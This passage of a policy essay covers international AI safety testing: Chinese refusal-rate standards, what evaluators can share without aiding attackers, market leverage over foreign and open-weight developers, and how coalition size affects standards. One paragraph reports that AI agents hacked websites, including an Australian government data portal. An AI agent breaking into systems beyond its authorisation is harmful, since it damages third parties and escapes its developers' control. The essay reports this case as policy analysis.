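Chinese standards are more specific about refusals. The technical document TC260-003, issued in 2024, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, and its successor became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in 2025. Under the 2024 document, a tester draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The tester also draws at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

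A Western evaluator would recognise this method. The document specifies a sample size and a pass mark, which most of the international texts leave for others to set. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% would still pass the first part about 10% of the time, but evaluators in any country could calculate that error and reduce it by asking more questions.

They couldn't agree on all the questions. The Chinese document's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power. The list also includes discrimination and infringements of people's rights, which many Western tests cover. But when CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, it measured how often they repeated narratives it considered misleading and favourable to the Chinese Communist Party. A developer that changed a model's political answers to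 satisfy one government could make the model do worse on the other's test.

An international standard could still specify how to draw the questions, count refusals and report errors, while leaving each government to choose its own list of questions. The lists might be nearly identical for questions that seek instructions on making a nerve agent. But readers might see "passed the international refusal test" and not ask which questions the tester used.

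### Can testers share details without helping attackers?

Governments can share most of their testing methods. Knowing that an evaluator recorded the number of attempts or calculated a confidence interval doesn't help anyone make weapons, and NAAIMES published its advice on both. But sharing a working attack, or a set of expert questions that fills gaps in a weapons recipe, could help someone cause harm. In its post on what evaluators should share, the Canadian government excluded details that would aid misuse or spoil the test.

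Sharing test questions also risks spoiling the test, because a developer could train its model on them and a rival government could not easily tell. Institutes can avoid this risk by sharing the specification and keeping their questions private, but then their results are harder to compare.

Suppose an American institute and a Chinese one each write 100 private questions to the same specification. A model answers 62 of the American questions correctly and 70 of the Chinese ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions each and the same percentages, the margin falls to about 4 points, and the institutes would know that the American set was probably harder. They could make this comparison with an open-weight model that both can download, without sharing their questions or a secret model.

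Neither government seems to have published a list of what it would exchange. Little public evidence shows how often published test material has helped an attacker, so officials have to judge sensitive cases by what the material would let someone do. That gives them reason to be careful with biological tests but little reason to withhold sample sizes.

### Can outsiders bind the leading developers?

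Governments can impose rules on foreign developers that want to sell in their markets. The EU has done this through the AI Act, which applies to American companies whether or not the US government signs a declaration.

A smaller country offers developers less revenue. Suppose a test costs $2 million and a developer earns $1 million a year in each of ten small countries. If every country required its own test, the developer would lose money and might leave all ten. If the countries accepted one shared test, it would spend $2 million to keep $10 million in annual revenue. This is a good argument for a coalition of states that host no leading developer, as long as they recognise one another's results and none of them adds a separate test later.

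Open-weight models are harder to control because users can download them from abroad. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes that the United States require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to host a foreign open model only if it has passed American safety certification. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. The requirement would affect Chinese developers even if Beijing signed no agreement, but it wouldn't remove copies people already had, and distributors outside American jurisdiction could ignore it.

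Rules about sales also don't cover some of the danger. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an agent does this during training or an internal test, there may be no product for Australia to keep off the market. Australia could ask for an explanation or prosecute a crime, but only the country where the developer works can readily send an inspector before an agent hacks a site.

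A coalition without the United States and China can regulate what American and Chinese companies sell to its members, but it has little power over what those companies build and use at home. The AI Office's enforcement powers are only a few months old, and no public case yet shows whether a leading developer would change a model, withdraw it from Europe or pay a penalty. A Chinese developer's refusal to comply would be especially informative, because most experience with the Code so far has been with American companies.

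### Does broad membership delay or weaken a standard?

Broad membership seems to delay formal standards. NAAIMES went from a meeting in December 2025 to a finished guide in July 2026, while SC 42's testing projects take years. But the guide didn't have to go through public enquiry or win a two-thirds vote, so some of the difference comes from procedure. A universal body can be quick when it isn't writing a standard. The UN General Assembly set the terms for its scientific panel in August 2025, and the panel published its preliminary report about ten months later.

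The evidence that adding members weakens a text is weaker. The September call, supported by 20 countries, demanded mandatory testing, while the Paris declaration, with six countries on its first list, involves evaluators only "where appropriate". Companies signed the Paris declaration but not the September call. This may explain the difference better than the number of governments does, because it is easier to demand strict tests when the companies that would have to take them don't need to agree to the text.

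Small groups can also avoid difficult subjects. The ten members of NAAIMES left agents, thresholds and human uplift studies out of their guide. China could put a 95% pass mark in a national document without persuading any other country, but even two governments might not agree on such a number.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of membership, because the texts have different subjects and legal weight. A better test would be for a NAAIMES member to get its national body to submit the July guide to SC 42. Researchers could then see which advice became a requirement, which disappeared and how long each argument took. They would also need the comment record to tell whether a clause disappeared because 49 countries couldn't agree on it or because somebody showed that it didn't work.
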